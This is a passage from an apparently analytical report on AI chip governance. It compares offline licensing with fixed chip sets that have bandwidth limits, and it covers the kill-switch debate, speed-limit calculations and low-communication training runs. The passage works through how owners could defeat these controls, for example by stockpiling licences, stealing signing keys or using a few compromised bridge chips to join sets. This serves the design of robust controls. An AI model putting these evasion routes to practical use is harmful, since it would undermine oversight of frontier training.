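The number of chips affected depends on how the meter fails. An owner who tampers with a meter by hand unlocks one chip and has to repeat the work on the next, while a mistake in a release of the meter's firmware affects every chip that can run it. Petrie considers it most important to prevent attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

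The entries below follow from the logic of Petrie's two designs, and tests on real hardware could change some of them.

| Failure | Chips affected | Would the authority notice? | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tampering with the record, meter or halting action | One chip per attack | Only through inspection or inconsistent readings | No |
| Device ID that owners can copy | Every chip with the copied ID | Not from licence applications | Only if firmware controls the ID |
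| Flaw in a signed firmware release | Every chip that can still load that release | Only if someone finds and reports the flaw | Yes, if the owner installs the fix and raises the minimum version |
| Rollback counter that owners can lower | One chip, or all chips with the same flaw | Only through inspection or reliable attestation | Probably not, since the owner can undo the update |
| Flaw in the root of trust | Every chip with the same hardware | Only if someone finds and reports the flaw | No, if the flaw is in fixed circuitry |
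| Theft of the authority's key | Every chip under that key | Possibly, if a chip reports a licence that the authority never issued | Only if the public key is in firmware and the owner installs a new one |
| Theft of the manufacturer's key | Every chip that accepts firmware signed with it | Possibly, if attestation identifies the exact firmware | Only if the chip can revoke the key and the owner installs the revocation |
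| False licence application | The chips in the application | Once an inspection or investigation exposes it | No update needed, since the authority can stop issuing licences |

Every fix in the last column that relies on an update needs the owner's cooperation, so updates do little against a hostile owner who already has a working bypass. They do protect against owners who haven't yet decided to cheat, and against thieves who steal chips that are already up to date.

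An owner's failure to renew a license is also weak evidence of a bypass. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses a similar problem with tracking chips. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal doesn't reliably indicate diversion. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If they last three years, the rough figure O'Gara and colleagues assume, an owner of 100,000 chips would retire about 90 a day, and a few bypassed chips could easily pass for retired ones.

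### Stockpiled licences

An owner can also delay a cut-off without bypassing anything, by saving up valid licences. Suppose a chip holds five unused 18-day licences when the authority stops issuing them. Those licences cover 90 days of continuous running, and the one already in use has up to 18 days left, so the chip can run for another 90 to 108 days. If renewal dates are evenly spread, the average across a fleet of such chips is 99 days, compared with nine days if no chip has spare licences.

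All the chips in the fleet can run together for the first 90 days. A fleet of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second (roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak at a precision commonly used for training), could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in that time. That is about 30 times the 10^25 operations that Al Ramiah and colleagues gave as an example of a starting ceiling on training runs. An authority that stopped issuing licences because of a dangerous run could easily be too late.

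If licences are measured in clock cycles, the stock lasts longer when the owner leaves chips idle and runs out sooner when the chips restart often. The owner can't move licences between chips as long as the device IDs are secure.

Expiry dates or attestation of used licences would limit stockpiling. Issuing fewer licences in advance would be simpler, but honest owners need some reserve in case renewals stop by accident.

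### When keys disable lawful users' chips

A licensing system can also fail by stopping chips that their owners are entitled to use. If the authority lost every copy of its private key, every chip that depends on that key would eventually stop. Backups reduce that risk, but each one is another place from which someone could steal the key.

A thief with the authority's key cannot directly switch off other people's chips, because a licence only grants permission. Lawful users would instead suffer from the response to the theft. If the authority abandoned the stolen key, owners would need firmware that recognised its replacement before they could renew their licences. Theft of the manufacturer's key is a more direct threat, because the thief could sign firmware that disables any chip it is installed on.

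The authority could also misuse its own key, for example by withholding licences to pressure a company or a foreign government. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a well-behaved authority would attract attackers who wanted to disrupt lawful AI work, because it had the power to stop that work. An attacker might not need the key if they could shut down the service that issues licences.

The damage from an outage depends on how many spare licences owners hold. If 100,000 chips run on 18-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates and owners hold no spares, about 5,600 chips stop on each day of the outage, or nearly 17,000 in three days. If every chip has one spare licence, none has to stop for the first 18 days. But that spare also lets a hostile owner keep running a chip for 18 more days after a deliberate cut-off.

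Flaws in the security blocks could also lock out legitimate users. Petrie acknowledges this risk and expects makers to manage it as they do for the many other circuits in a chip. Another goal in the paper is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to leak data or manipulate computations. But the chip must export about 10 kilobytes of random-looking requests at each renewal, and the operator of an isolated data centre might worry about what else they contained.

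### The kill-switch objection

In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, was planning a bill that, according to Reuters, would have directed US regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and required it to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. These claims were about what Nvidia could build, and they don't show that an H20 contained such a feature.

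Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors giving anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that its chips should never have such features. It called kill switches single points of failure and a gift to hackers, and compared one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

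Some of Nvidia's objections don't apply to offline licensing. Nvidia objects to controls that work remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, but a licensing scheme can be public and needs no remote access to the chip. The Clipper chip was meant to give the government access to private communications, whereas a licence check doesn't need access to the owner's data. Nvidia also lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its processors, but a licensing rule could be limited to high-performance data-centre chips.

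The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer. Under offline licensing, the car would stop by itself unless the dealer kept sending permission. Chip owners already depend on Nvidia's firmware key, but a bad update only affects chips that somebody installs it on. If licences stop coming, every chip eventually stops without anyone touching it. Licensing therefore does create a new point of failure, even if the design is public and the cryptography is sound.

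CSIS is more concerned about trust in American products. It warns that even tracking requirements could push customers towards suppliers they see as neutral, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. The F-35 example is an analogy, not evidence about chip sales, but buyers would probably have more reason to worry about a licence that could stop their chips than about a tracking feature.

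US policy has so far focused on tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported chips. The draft that CSIS analysed prohibited features that disable a chip without due process, but ordered a study of further measures such as throttling. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described the act as a proposal in late 2026. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tool for verifying chips' identity and location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

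Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that that tool doesn't switch chips off, and neither would the act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the act's requirements, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed by Infobae. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, which would revive the argument about kill switches.

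Advocates of licensing have three main technical replies. The first is to require several signers, so that no single thief or government can issue licences alone. If six of nine signers must approve each licence, a thief needs six keys. But any four signers can then block everyone's licences by refusing to sign, and the arrangement would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer if all nine were close American allies.

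Long-lasting licences give owners time to find another way to renew during an outage. Petrie mentions satellite links and hand-carried storage devices as emergency options. Long-lasting licences also make the cut-off slower, as spare licences do.

Separate keys for each batch limit the damage if one key is stolen, and could also limit the lockout if one is lost. They don't protect against an authority that holds all the keys and misuses them. To guard against that misuse, O'Gara and colleagues rely on legal limits on the authority's powers, judicial review and a published design that owners can examine. Those safeguards could reassure a company governed by the same laws as the authority, but a foreign buyer would have to trust another country's courts to restrain their own government.

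## Designing a fixed set and its outside bandwidth limit

A fixed set avoids much of the kill-switch objection because its chips work until they wear out, without anyone having to renew their permission. The restriction only affects how fast they can exchange data with chips outside their group. Its effectiveness depends mainly on the size of the group, the speed limit at its edge and the equipment that enforces both.

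### Why training needs fast links

One chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers divide the work among many chips. In a standard method called data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different parts of the training text. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes, one for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The groups then average their gradients, update their copies and start the next step. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart, leaving the developer with many poorly trained models.

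A gradient is as large as the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per entry. Each group has to send and receive that much at every step, which lasts only a few seconds.

Answering a user's question needs much less communication. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 kilobytes (KB).

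The chips in a fixed set authenticate each other before they exchange data at full speed. Traffic to the outside goes through a channel that is fast enough for tokens but much too slow for gradients, which need far more bandwidth.

### A closed list or an adjustable cap

In the fixed set that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips use a root of trust to protect the connections within their pod. They also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

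With the adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic ID, checks the ID of any chip that tries to exchange data with it, and refuses new partners once it reaches its cap. There is no permanent list of members. An authority can raise the cap for an owner it trusts, who could then build a larger cluster from the same hardware. It can also lower the cap, and chips that check in and receive a lower cap then limit or shut down their connections.

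This flexibility brings back some of the problems of licensing. The authority again has power over chips it has already allowed someone to buy, and its signing key is again worth stealing. An owner could also block the message that lowers the cap, just as they could block a command to stop. To counter this, the cap could fall back to a low default unless the authority renewed it. But the cap would then be a kind of licence, and an outage at the authority could break up lawful clusters.

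O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on how many chips each chip can communicate with, which doesn't by itself limit the size of the cluster. Chips can average gradients by passing them round a ring, where each chip needs only two partners however long the ring is. A fixed set doesn't have this weakness, because all its members share one closed list and none has a fast connection to any chip outside it. An adjustable cap would need some way to count all the chips in a connected group.

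### How large a set should be

A set has to be large enough for useful work but too small to train a frontier model by itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 operations as an example of a starting ceiling. The table shows how long sets of different sizes would take to reach it, assuming they use H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Chips in the set | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
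|---|---|
| 8 | 99 years |
| 128 | 6.2 years |
| 1,024 | 9 months |
| 16,384 | 18 days |

If a fixed set is meant to allow inference on large models, it needs enough chips to run them. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s at its normal precision of 16 bits per parameter. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some of the best models of 2024 needed around ten chips to run, but ran considerably more efficiently on larger groups, perhaps of about 128. They use 128 chips as their example of a set size, and Meta used groups of the same size for most of Llama's initial training. An authority that also wanted to restrict inference on large models could choose a much smaller set, such as four chips.

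Based on the table, a limit of 128 chips looks reasonable for the H100. But 128 chips that are each ten times as fast would reach 10^25 operations in about seven months. A rule that will apply to several generations of chips should therefore limit a set's combined performance instead of its number of chips.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes amending US export rules from January 2025 so that a firm in certain less trusted countries could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as fixed sets and bandwidth limits. If a firm could connect all 1,700 chips, they would perform 10^25 operations in about 170 days, while a set of 128 would need at least six years. Chip firms would write the exact specifications, subject to official approval. Burga would not relax controls for China or Russia, because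 a determined state might bypass the features.

### Where to enforce the boundary

A designer could enforce the boundary in at least four places, and each gives a different view of the cluster.

| Place | What it can see | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Its own links and the chips at the other end | The limit moves with the chip if someone smuggles it | It needs the chip maker's help and probably new hardware |
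| Network card | Traffic between its server and the wider network | Other firms could add it to existing servers | It doesn't see the direct links between chips |
| Network switch | The devices connected to it | Inspectors can examine it | A smuggler can leave it behind |
| Management software | The layout of the whole cluster | Operators already use it | The owner may be able to alter it cheaply |

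The software that can monitor the cluster most fully is therefore the hardest to trust. O'Gara and colleagues consider it the easiest option when the owner is cooperative, but doubt that a regulator could secure it against a hostile owner. Data centres also arrange their networks differently and buy equipment from several suppliers, so one tool might not work in all of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for network taps, which copy traffic so that an inspector can check it. Tapping each chip would mean modifying both the memory packaged with the chip and proprietary links that carry terabytes a second. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less.

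*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the network card as a promising place for a device that inspects and controls traffic. One reason is that an H100 can exchange only 128 GB a second over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network, compared with about 900 GB a second with nearby chips over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection. Amazon already uses special network cards as a security boundary between its cloud customers. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be costly to replace.

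Scher and Thiergart would enforce the limit outside the chip. Their design uses networking equipment with a physical switch that has a slow and a fast position, so the setting is visible to an inspector or a security camera. Ordinary Ethernet cables are too fast for the slow position, because they typically carry at least a gigabit a second, a thousand times the limit in the calculation below. Inspectors would also need to check for altered cables and hidden radio transmitters, and might have to put each pod inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

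Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, but only for a country that has signed an agreement and admits inspectors. Stopping a smuggler requires a limit inside the chip, which Ansari rates as speculative. A designer who wants to stop evasion by both signatory countries and smugglers would need both inspections and a limit inside the chip.

### Giving keys only to members

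Encryption lets a chip enforce the boundary without monitoring the whole cluster. If a chip encrypts everything it sends over its fast links, only chips with the right key can read the data, wherever the owner routes it.

Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure for forming such a cluster. A trusted processor beside each AI chip handles the keys:

1. Someone declares which chips will send data to which others, using each chip's unique ID.
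2. Each trusted processor works out from this which chips it has to send data to.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority for the keys and for permission to connect.
4. It generates a random session key to encrypt everything that its own chip sends.
5. It encrypts this session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys and use it to decrypt the incoming data. They can first check that the sender has approval too.

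A fixed set could use the local table, listing only its own members. An adjustable cap fits better with the outside authority, which could count the whole cluster by adding up the requests. The authority could also attach time or bandwidth limits to its approval.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A set of 128 chips then needs 128 session keys, rather than the 8,128 needed for a separate key per pair. However, a compromised member holds keys that other members also use. Some network switches add up gradients in transit, so they would also need keys and would have to become trusted members of the set.

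Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. At 900 GB a second, this would require 6.8 × 10^13 operations a second, or roughly 3 per cent of an H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. Encrypting and authenticating PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 per cent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the load.

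The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe traffic, but a fixed set would need them for NVLink too. According to Petrie and Aarne, as of April 2025 Nvidia had suggested that its next-generation Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink, but had not published details. Chip makers have a commercial reason to add this encryption, since customers want to protect valuable models from anyone who taps the links. Without the circuits, chips could authenticate each other at random intervals or check only a sample of the traffic, which would be cheaper but less secure.

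Encryption controls who can read the data, but not how fast it travels. If only members could read what left the set, it couldn't deliver answers to users. The design therefore needs a separate channel for outsiders and a trusted component that limits how many bytes pass through that channel. This component is as important as the keys and needs the same kind of protection as the meter in a licensing scheme.

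### Replacing failed chips

Chips in a large cluster fail often enough that a fixed set has to allow for replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question and don't offer a design. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, a set of 128 would lose about six in its first year and 29 over five years.

Including spares from the start would be the simplest solution, but an owner could use them immediately, so the authority would have to count them as working chips. At the same failure rate, a set would have to start with about 165 chips to have 128 left after five years.

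Alternatively, an authority could sign a new membership list that removes the failed chip and adds its replacement. The remaining members would have to reject the old list permanently, perhaps by storing the list's version number in a counter that can only rise. Otherwise the owner could switch between lists and gain one usable chip with every supposed repair. The authority would also have to check that the new chip didn't belong to another set. The members would have to generate new session keys so that the removed chip couldn't read their traffic.

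Signing a new list of chips after each repair would probably work, but whoever can sign that list can also add extra chips to it. A fixed set that allows repairs therefore needs a well-protected signing key, much like a licensing scheme. The key would be less of a threat to lawful owners than a licensing key, because a set that never received another signature would keep running and shrink only as its chips failed.

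With an adjustable cap, any chip with a valid ID could replace the failed chip as long as the total stayed within the cap.

### Setting the speed limit

Scher and Thiergart calculate an example limit for sets of 128 H100s, using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. They want the limit to make training across sets about a hundred times slower without slowing text inference.

They start with conventional training. One step takes about 6.2 seconds, and in that time each set has to send 810 GB of gradients and receive as much back:

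810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

A developer facing a speed limit would switch to methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that each set sends a hundredth of the data and does so a hundredth as often, while its chips continue computing during the transfer. Each set then sends 8.1 GB every 620 seconds:

8.1 GB ÷ 620 s ≈ 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s)

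For inference, they use a published speed of about 5,000 tokens a second on 16 GPUs when the model is reading prompts. A set of 128 would read eight times as many, or 40,000:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 85 KB/s

When the model generates text, it handles about a fifth as many tokens and needs only 17 KB/s. A cross-check based on how fast a set takes in text during training gives 45 KB/s.

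They recommend a limit of 125 KB/s in each direction, equal to 1 megabit a second. This is about 1.5 times what inference needs and less than a hundredth of what distributed training needs.

| Activity | Speed needed by each set | Compared with the 125 KB/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 131 GB/s | About 1 million times the limit |
| Distributed training | 13.1 MB/s | 105 times the limit |
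| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 68% of the limit |
| Generating text | 17 KB/s | 14% of the limit |

At the bandwidth limit, sending 8.1 GB takes 18 hours, so chips that should exchange updates every ten minutes could do so only every 18 hours. A training run planned for three months would take about 26 years.

Developers can also divide a model by layers, so that each set handles a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This method, called pipeline parallelism, needs less communication than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart test it with 128 sets of 128 chips whose owner claims to be running inference. They assume the owner has designed the model to pass on only 5,000 numbers per token, compared with Llama's 16,384. At 16 bits per number, the bandwidth limit allows 12.5 tokens a second. Even if better methods raised this a hundredfold, to 1,250, training would be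 about 2,000 times slower than Llama's, which processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

Based on these figures, the earlier idea of keeping traffic outside a pod below 1 GB/s would slow conventional training by a factor of about 131 if the limit applied to the whole pod, but it would not slow the distributed version. If the limit applied to each chip, a pod of 128 could send 128 GB/s in total, nearly enough for conventional training at full speed. A rule therefore has to specify whether its limit applies to each chip or to the whole set.

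### Loading a model through a slow channel

The speed limit also slows the loading of new models. At 125 KB/s, copying Llama's 810 GB into a set takes 75 days. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this would make the chips unusable.

Their remedy is to allow full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but they leave the details to future work. The window could be short, because a single 400-gigabit-per-second link would load the model in about 16 seconds.

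A long window would undermine the limit. If sets could communicate freely for one hour in every 48, their owner could train across them at full speed during that hour. This would slow training by a factor of only 48, less than half the intended factor of 105. To preserve the intended slowdown, the window could be no longer than about 27 minutes, even if the owner did no training between windows. A window of a minute or two would leave a much larger margin.

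An authority could also allow high speed only for incoming data, since loading a model doesn't require the set to send much out. Any design needs a way to measure the length of the window and the time since the last one. In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors and cameras could do this. A chip enforcing its own windows would need a trustworthy clock, which is one of the harder parts to build.

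### How firm the numbers are

Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration. They describe several of the inputs as rough:

- They call the adjustment for distributed training "rough and a large source of error". It multiplies two hundredfold savings from separate experiments, and the experiment on compressing gradients only involved fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model.
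- They also call the estimate of inference speed a major source of error. Throughput per chip probably changes with the size of the set, and there is little public data on large inference clusters.
- The final figure rests on what they call rough guesses at key values. They had no access to AI companies' private data, and they make no allowance for future training methods.

The adjustment for distributed training matters most. If developers could reduce communication by a factor of 100,000 instead of 10,000, the same limit would slow training only about tenfold.

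Other assumptions are deliberately cautious. The calculation assumes that inference consists almost entirely of reading prompts and that the tokens aren't compressed. Scher and Thiergart think compression could shrink a token to less than one bit. At one bit each, 40,000 tokens a second would need only 5 KB/s, so the authority could set a much lower limit.

The calculation also covers only text. A 1 MB image would take eight seconds to leave the set, and all users of those 128 chips would share the same channel. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many sets to text and supervising the others more closely, or letting models accept images but produce only text.

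They also assume that most of the computing in a training run goes into updating the model. If developers instead used most of it to generate training data, sets could generate the data separately and send it out as text. The sets would still need a new copy of the model whenever it changed, and each copy would take 75 days to transfer at 125 KB/s, so the high-speed windows would matter even more.

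The right limit also depends on the chips and the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with P parameters, a set that performs C operations a second and processes T tokens per step therefore takes 6PT/C seconds per step. Its gradient takes up 2P bytes, so the speed it needs is

2P ÷ (6PT/C) = C/(3T) bytes per second

The size of the model cancels out of the formula, so training a larger model on the same set wouldn't need a faster channel, as long as the number of tokens per step stayed the same. With 128 H100s at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, and the 131,072 tokens that each of Meta's groups processed per step, the formula gives 130 GB/s, which matches Scher and Thiergart's figure.

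For inference, smaller models need more bandwidth because the same chips process more tokens a second. If throughput rises in proportion as models shrink, a set running a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4.3 MB/s, and a limit of 125 KB/s would leave it idle most of the time. The owner would do better with sets of about four chips, each set having its own 125 KB/s channel. Scher and Thiergart also suggest smaller sets for owners who want higher throughput. Faster chips would also need a faster channel for inference, so a limit built permanently into one generation of chips could be too low for the next.

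Scher and Thiergart's example only partly fills the gap Ansari found in research on bandwidth thresholds, because the legitimate use they consider is text inference. Scientific simulations spread across many chips can also exchange large amounts of data, and with a 125 KB/s limit, many such simulations would have to fit within a single set.

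## What fails when a fixed set is bypassed

Bypassing a fixed set lets the owner combine sets into a cluster large enough for frontier training. It doesn't switch on any chips, since they already run at full speed inside their sets. The owner can break the enforcement so that chips exchange data faster than permitted. Training methods can also improve until the permitted amount of communication is enough, even if the enforcement works perfectly. In that case, there has been no tampering and there is nothing to repair.

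### When the boundary gives way

Chips in a set check the identity of any chip that tries to exchange data with them. If a flaw in that check lets outsiders pass as members, the set grows beyond its authorised size. O'Gara and colleagues name the pod's root of trust as a likely target. An attacker who tampers with chips by hand has to alter every member that should accept the outsiders, whereas a flaw in the members' shared firmware could let outsiders into every set of the same make. Theft of the key that signs membership lists could do the same, and, as with a stolen licensing key, the chips would show no damage.

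If the cap is adjustable, an attacker will want to raise it. O'Gara and colleagues describe doing this by physically tampering with chips or by giving them instructions that the authority never approved. Tampering affects one chip at a time, but an unapproved instruction that the chips accept could turn a whole fleet into one cluster. Old instructions are also a risk. If an authority lowers an owner's cap from 1,024 chips to 128, the owner may still have the earlier, validly signed file, so each chip has to store a record of which instruction is newest.

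The component that limits how fast data moves in and out of a set can fail even if the membership list is correct. An ordinary server can then pass gradients between sets at high speed. A design that restricts only the direct links between chips has this gap from the start, because data can travel over the PCIe connection to the server's main processor and on to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect this detour to slow training somewhat, and suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection as a further deterrent.

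Extra delay would slow conventional training, in which chips exchange data constantly, but would have much less effect on methods that exchange data rarely and in bulk. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled such methods over internet connections and found that delay had no significant effect, since each transfer takes far longer than the delay. A designer worried about these methods has to limit the number of bytes transferred.

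### A few chips can join many sets

Under offline licensing, an owner who wants to run 16,384 unlicensed chips has to bypass the licence on all 16,384. Bypassing fixed sets may require compromising far fewer chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between sets that are supposed to be separate. The other chips could remain unmodified and within the rules.

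Suppose the 16,384 chips form 256 sets of 64. The owner can join the sets by compromising one chip in each, a total of 256, or about 1.6 per cent of the fleet. If each chip takes the same effort to compromise, joining the sets takes one sixty-fourth of the effort of unlocking an unlicensed fleet of the same size. Larger sets require fewer compromised chips. Sets of 128 would require 128, or 0.8 per cent of the fleet, while sets of 16 would require 1,024, or 6.3 per cent.

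This advantage applies only to attacks that someone has to repeat on each chip. A stolen signing key or a firmware flaw shared by every chip could defeat either scheme across the whole fleet.

The argument also assumes that one chip can carry all the traffic its set needs for training. Take H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and suppose the fleet processes about 16.8 million tokens per step, as Meta's did for much of Llama 3.1's training. Each of the 256 sets then handles 65,536 tokens. By the formula used earlier for the outside limit, the speed each set needs in each direction is

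(64 × 4 × 10^14) ÷ (3 × 65,536) ≈ 130 GB/s

One bridge per set is too slow for conventional training. An H100's PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s each way, and through a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 GB/s, training would run at well under half its normal speed. Three bridges per set, each with its own link, would be enough. They would use 768 chips in total, only 4.7 per cent of the fleet.

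With low-communication training, one bridge is more than enough. The hypothetical method that Scher and Thiergart assumed would reduce the required bandwidth to about 13 MB/s, which a good home internet connection can carry. The 1.6 per cent figure is therefore optimistic for an attacker who trains conventionally, but reasonable for one who uses low-communication training.

A bridge also has to get its traffic past the outside limit, and whether it can depends on where the limit is enforced. If each chip limits its own traffic, a compromised chip can ignore its limit. If a separate device at the edge of the set limits all outside traffic to 125 KB/s, the bridge gets less than a hundredth of the speed it needs, even with low-communication training. The owner would have to compromise the edge device instead. There might be only one per set, which still leaves 256 targets, but a designer can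 protect 256 devices much more strongly than 16,384 chips.

A smuggler could still remove the edge device, unless the chips refused to work without it.

### How training can use less communication

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decentralised training, divides methods for reducing communication into sending data less often and sending less each time. Both matter because the connection between distant data centres may carry only hundreds of megabits a second, compared with over 200 gigabits a second within a cluster.

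The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers introduced in 2023. Applied to fixed sets, it would work like this:

1. Every set starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each set trains its copy alone on different data, for perhaps 30 or several hundred steps.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, combines the changes from all those steps.
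4. It compresses the pseudo-gradient and sends it out.
5. The sets average all the pseudo-gradients and apply the average to the original copy, which gives every set the same starting point for the next round.

In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the sets exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training during the transfer.

Compression can greatly reduce the amount of data participants send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) split the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits it takes at 32 bits per number. Each participant recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes accumulated until they were large enough to send.

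These methods waste some computing because copies that train separately drift apart, and the average of several good sets of changes may be worse than any one of them. This problem tends to grow with more local steps and more copies.

### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 they called it the largest run of its kind. The largest earlier run in their comparison was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model with a checkpoint from 2025. In May, Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, reported a much smaller run in July.

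| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
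| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over the run, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's tokens per unit of computing |

(The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100.)

Each Covenant participant was in effect a small fixed set, with at least eight chips joined by fast links and a slow link to the other participants. Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size, had needed 8.3 minutes to communicate after every 38 minutes of training.

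The bandwidth figures for Covenant are harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) for each participant's downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. At 14 bits per number, one compressed update is about 2 GB, and a participant had to download up to 19 of them. At 500 Mb/s that takes ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The stated speeds may apply to each GPU instead of each participant. If they were per participant, the chips would have been computing only 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

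The model's quality shows that this kind of training works. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the training data and methods also differed, so the comparison can't show how much computing the slow links wasted. Consilience scored 24 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

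*Agora* offers a better comparison because it also trained a reference model in one place, and the distributed model came within a small margin of it. It also differs in using pipeline parallelism, so no participant needed enough memory to hold the whole model. That would help an owner of very small sets, though the run was tiny by frontier standards.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the example ceiling of 10^25 and about an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. No run published so far with links this slow would have exceeded such a ceiling.

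### Testing the new methods against the limit

Ansari cites a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues that the long-term usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly questionable" because developers can now distribute large-scale training with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That reduction would make a 1 GB/s limit ineffective, but the traffic would still be about 10,000 times the 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

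Covenant's method saves much more communication than that, though less than the 10,000-fold Scher and Thiergart allowed for. The compression is 73-fold relative to their baseline of 16 bits per number, and communicating only every 30 steps brings the total saving to about 2,200-fold. Covenant's participants also processed three times as many tokens per step as Meta's groups, which reduces the need for communication by another factor of three. A set of 128 H100s using Covenant's method would therefore need about 20 MB/s, or 160 times the limit.

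The same limit restrains small sets much less, because they compute more slowly and so have less to send. A Covenant participant with eight B200s produced one 2 GB update every 20 minutes, which is only 13 times what a 125 KB/s channel can carry. For a set of four H100s, the corresponding figure is about five. (These figures assume that a server averages the updates and returns a single one of the same size. If every set had to download every other set's update, as Covenant's participants did, the limit would slow them much more.)

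Small sets cost more to join with compromised chips, but an owner with many small sets also has many outside channels. An authority could offset this by setting each set's bandwidth limit in proportion to its computing performance, so that a set of four chips would get 1/32 of the bandwidth of a set of 128. Small sets also have less memory, which limits the size of the model each can train. In Rahman's configurations, a node needs roughly 14 GB for each billion parameters it trains, so four H100s could train a model of about 23 billion parameters, and anything larger would have to be split between sets.

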